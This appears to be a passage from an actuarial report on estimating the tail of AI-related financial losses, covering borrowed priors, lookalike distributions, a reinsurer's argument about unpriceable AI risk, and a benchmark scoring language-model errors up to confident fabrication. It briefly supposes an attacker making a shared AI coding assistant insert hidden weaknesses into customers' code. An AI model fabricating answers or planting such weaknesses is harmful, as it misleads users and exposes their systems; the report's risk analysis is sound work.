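The range for earthquakes alone is as wide as the range across many of the other fields, and it comes from seismic theory instead of a sample of losses. The cyber incident figures come from earlier studies that Eling co-wrote, and they are higher than most of the later estimates by Eling and colleagues.

A prior for AI based on this list would be too high and too confident. Chen and colleagues compiled the list to show that infinite-mean models occur in practice, so it favours fields with heavy tails. The midpoints of the first six rows average 1.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. By the earlier formula, a prior with these values would count as about 32 losses, so with ten AI losses it would largely determine the result.

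There is no causal reason for AI losses to share a tail index with earthquake or windstorm losses. The size of an earthquake loss depends on the energy released and the buildings nearby, while the size of an AI loss depends on who uses the system and how quickly they notice a fault. Catastrophe data are more useful for testing methods than for estimating the AI tail index, as in the earlier study that paired earthquake losses with energy.

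### Lookalike distributions

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing a whole distribution from a similar process until enough AI data exist. The method has six steps:

1. Divide a workflow into stages. The example is a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them.
2. Choose a distribution for the cost or delay at each stage without AI, preferably from data.
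3. For each stage that AI takes over, replace this with a "lookalike" distribution.
4. Link the stages, either with a Markov chain, which gives the chance of moving between states such as normal operation and failure, or with a copula, which describes how the delays depend on each other.
5. Simulate the workflow many times and measure the average and extreme results.
6. Compare the workflow with no AI, some AI and full AI.

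Perrier describes two ways to build the lookalike. The first starts from the distribution for a comparable machine and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. For example, an AI picking robot might usually be faster than a person but have a 2% chance of a very long delay. The second starts from the distribution for the process without AI, re-estimates its parameters as AI data arrive, and changes the type of distribution if a statistical test shows a poor fit.

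In Perrier's examples, neither approach borrows a tail index. In the first, the comparable machine has a gamma distribution, whose γ is 0, so the mixture's tail index is the one the analyst assumed for extreme failures. The second starts from a Weibull distribution, which also has γ = 0 whatever its parameters. New data cannot make γ positive until the test rejects the Weibull distribution, and a test on a few dozen ordinary delays may never do so.

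The results of the delivery example depend heavily on its assumptions. Full AI lowers the delay or cost that only 5% of simulations exceed from 42.8 to 30.6 when a copula links the stages, but raises it from 91 to 167 when a Markov chain links them. Perrier also uses a distribution with a mean of 3.7 to represent rare, extreme forecasting errors, but ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so the errors meant to be extreme are usually smaller than the ordinary ones. Perrier presents the example as hypothetical, and it does not test whether any lookalike resembles real AI losses.

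An analyst should validate a match by choosing the lookalike and the threshold in advance, then checking how well they predict new AI losses. Ten losses can be enough to rule out a very poor match but not a moderately poor one. Suppose one candidate has γ = 1 and another has γ = 1.5. Favouring the correct candidate by 20 to 1 would take, on average, about 42 large AI losses if it is the first and about 32 if it is the second.

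A more promising test would use a task that both people and AI systems perform, such as driving or handling customer claims, at a company that records losses from both in the same way. If γ is similar for people and AI in several such tasks, using human losses to estimate γ for AI in another task becomes more credible. The company would need to assign cases at random or adjust for difficulty, because AI systems often get the easier ones.

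### AI losses without a precedent

In August 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re argued that insurers cannot use data to price much of the AI and cyber tail. The worst events, such as a failure in an AI model on which many businesses depend, have not yet happened at scale, so insurers cannot measure their frequency or fit a distribution. Any number a pricing model produces for these events therefore comes from an assumption.

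Gen Re gives the example of an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a limit of $2 million, and $150 million in annual premiums. The insurer can estimate from its own claims that ordinary incidents cost about $50 million a year. But 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant. If an attacker made the assistant insert a hidden weakness into their code, the insurer could owe up to $8 billion. Gen Re recommends a contractual limit on the payment for such an event. A limit of $100,000 per policy would reduce the maximum to $400 million, or 267% of annual premiums, without requiring an estimate of the event's probability.

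Gen Re sells reinsurance, so it benefits when insurers cap or exclude losses that it would otherwise share. The cap also limits only what the insurer pays. In the example, customers would bear up to $7.6 billion of losses that the insurer would otherwise have covered, and a regulator concerned with harm to society would still need an estimate of the whole loss.

The argument about data is still hard to dismiss, because extrapolating from ordinary AI losses assumes that one power law covers both the recorded incidents and a failure unlike any of them. Neither pooling nor a control variate can test that assumption. Gen Re goes slightly too far in calling the probability impossible to estimate, because time without an event provides some information, though very little. If the annual probability is constant, three years without an event rule out only values above 63% at 95% confidence.

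### How severe are the errors of language models?

Language models make many severe errors in tests, and these might substitute for data on rare financial losses. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked each of 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions across eight subjects and five difficulty levels. Other language models scored each answer for severity in steps of 0.5, from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication).

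Wang summarises the scores with a formula from earthquake research. If N is the number of errors with a score of at least m, then

log₁₀ N = a − b × m.

A smaller slope b means that severe errors make up a larger share of the total.

We could calculate γ from the slope b only if we knew how scores translate into money. If each extra point multiplies the loss by 10^c, the chance of a loss above x falls as x^(−b/c), so γ = c/b. With b = 1, γ is about 0.5 if each point triples the loss, 1 if it multiplies the loss by ten, and 2 if it multiplies the loss by a hundred. Nobody has measured c, and we have no reason to assume it is constant. For example, a fabricated court ruling costs nothing if the reader ignores it and may cost a great deal if a lawyer relies on it, but it gets the same score either way.

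Like the MIT tracker's ratings, the scores have an upper limit. Wang acknowledges that a bounded scale cannot support claims about the far tail, and uses "heavy-tailed" to mean only that severe errors are more common than an exponential distribution would predict.

One of Wang's experiments is still relevant because it tests whether a tail slope from one setting predicts severe errors in another. Wang fitted the slope to errors on the two easiest levels of questions and used it to predict the number of errors scoring 3 or more on the two hardest. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was 0.44. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models and too low for the other 17.

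The average slope was almost the same for easy questions (0.92) and hard questions (0.96). The predictions failed mainly because hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. Similarly, even if γ were the same for chatbots and for agents that make payments, severe financial losses could be much more frequent for the agents. This is another reason to borrow only γ and to estimate the frequency of large losses from AI data.

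Slopes also differed by subject, but the order was not consistent across models. On average, finance and biology had the heaviest tails and law the lightest, but agreement between the models' rankings was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing a source because it covers the same subject would therefore not have been a reliable way to find a similar tail.

Whether larger models had heavier or lighter tails depended on the threshold. When Wang chose a threshold for each model separately, larger models had heavier tails, with a rank correlation between size and b of −0.56. With a threshold of 1.5 for every model, larger models had lighter tails, with a correlation of +0.84. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small mistakes, but fabrications account for more of the severe errors that remain.

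The upper limit of the scale may explain part of the negative correlation. Six models had a threshold of 3, and five of them have fewer than 10 billion parameters. That threshold leaves only the scores 3, 3.5 and 4. If errors were spread evenly across these three scores, Wang's formula would give a slope of 0.58, compared with 0.22 for errors spread evenly from 0.5 to 4. A high threshold therefore makes the tail look lighter, and the small models were more likely to have one. Human ratings gave an even stronger negative correlation, −0.86, but for only 11 models with about 35 rated answers each.

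### Measurements that could accompany AI losses

The datasets above share events with a list of AI losses only by chance, so none is ready to use as a control variate. No study appears to have tested a control variate for AI losses, and the following are only possibilities.

#### People affected

The closest existing example is Advisen's cyber data, which records the number of affected accounts for 90,821 incidents and a known loss for 5,789. Eling and colleagues analysed the two quantities separately and did not report how often the largest values of both occur in the same incident. It would be useful to check this before collecting similar data for AI. If 4,000 incidents had both figures, the largest tenth would contain 400 losses, enough to estimate a tail dependence of 0.5 to within about 0.05. If the dependence were weak for data breaches, where each affected account adds to the cost,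 it would probably be weaker for AI incidents in general.

The published estimates give a reason not to substitute the number of people affected for the loss. For malicious incidents in Advisen with bootstrap thresholds, γ is 1.56 for the number of accounts and 1.19 for the financial loss. If the two are closely linked, an incident with ten times as many accounts has only about six times the financial loss. So multiplying the number of people affected by a fixed cost per person would make the tail of the estimated losses too heavy. Using the number of people as a control variate avoids this problem.

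The number of people affected is most promising for AI incidents that harm many users in similar ways, such as a privacy breach or a faulty medical chatbot. Analysts could test this measure separately for each type of incident, but each group would then contain even fewer large losses.

#### News reports

The AI Incident Database links each incident to its news reports, so the number of reports is known even when the loss is not. That is a major advantage, but many losses become public through press coverage. For that reason alone, incidents with a known loss will tend to have more reports, so they are not a random sample.

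The count also depends on factors unrelated to cost. A famous company attracts more coverage than an unknown one, and older incidents have had more time to accumulate reports. An analyst could reduce these problems by counting only independent reports that appeared in the first month and before any loss figure was published, but there might be too few of these to rank the incidents reliably.

#### Severity ratings

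The MIT tracker's severity ratings cover all its incidents, but ties at the top rating can make their Hill estimate zero. The adapted estimator would then have to divide by zero. A finer scale would help only if the extra detail were reliable. When Wang reduced the nine-point scale to five levels, the rank correlation between the new and original slopes was only 0.16.

The ratings may also not be comparable between incidents with known and unknown losses. The language model that assigns them uses news reports, which sometimes mention the loss. A rating may therefore partly reflect the loss itself when it is known, whereas the model has to use other details when it is not. Removing all amounts of money from the reports and rating every incident again would make the ratings comparable.

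#### Outage length

Service providers can log the length of every outage, including those that cause no reported loss, so this measurement avoids many of the problems of press coverage. The earlier model of a spreading failure also gives a reason to expect outage length and loss to be dependent, because damage grows exponentially until someone contains the failure. If the growth rate is the same for every failure, the longest failures are also the most expensive, and the tail dependence is 1. In practice, though, a short outage at a payment company may cost more than a long one at a photo-editing service.

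Multiplying the length of an outage by the number of users would account for some of this difference, and the product may track losses more closely than either quantity alone. But many AI incidents involve no outage. A model can give false advice or approve fraudulent payments while running normally, so outage data could improve the estimate only for losses caused by outages.

#### Share prices

The change in share price can be measured for any incident at a listed company. McLemore and Mihov cite a 2024 study by Durongkadej and colleagues, which found that the share prices of financial institutions fell after AI-related incidents. For large companies, however, most losses would be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements, which are often 1% or more. A loss of $25 million is only 0.005% of the value of a $500 billion company. Share prices might identify the largest losses, but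 they also reflect expected lawsuits and lost customers, which a record of direct losses may exclude.

#### Choosing between them

An analyst who tries several measurements on ten large losses and keeps the best one will overestimate how useful it is. Suppose four independent measurements each have a true tail dependence of 0.5. The highest of the four estimates will average about 0.66, which makes the expected variance reduction look about 75% larger than it is. It would be safer to choose the measurement using cyber or bank data, where large losses are more common, and then apply that same measurement to AI losses.
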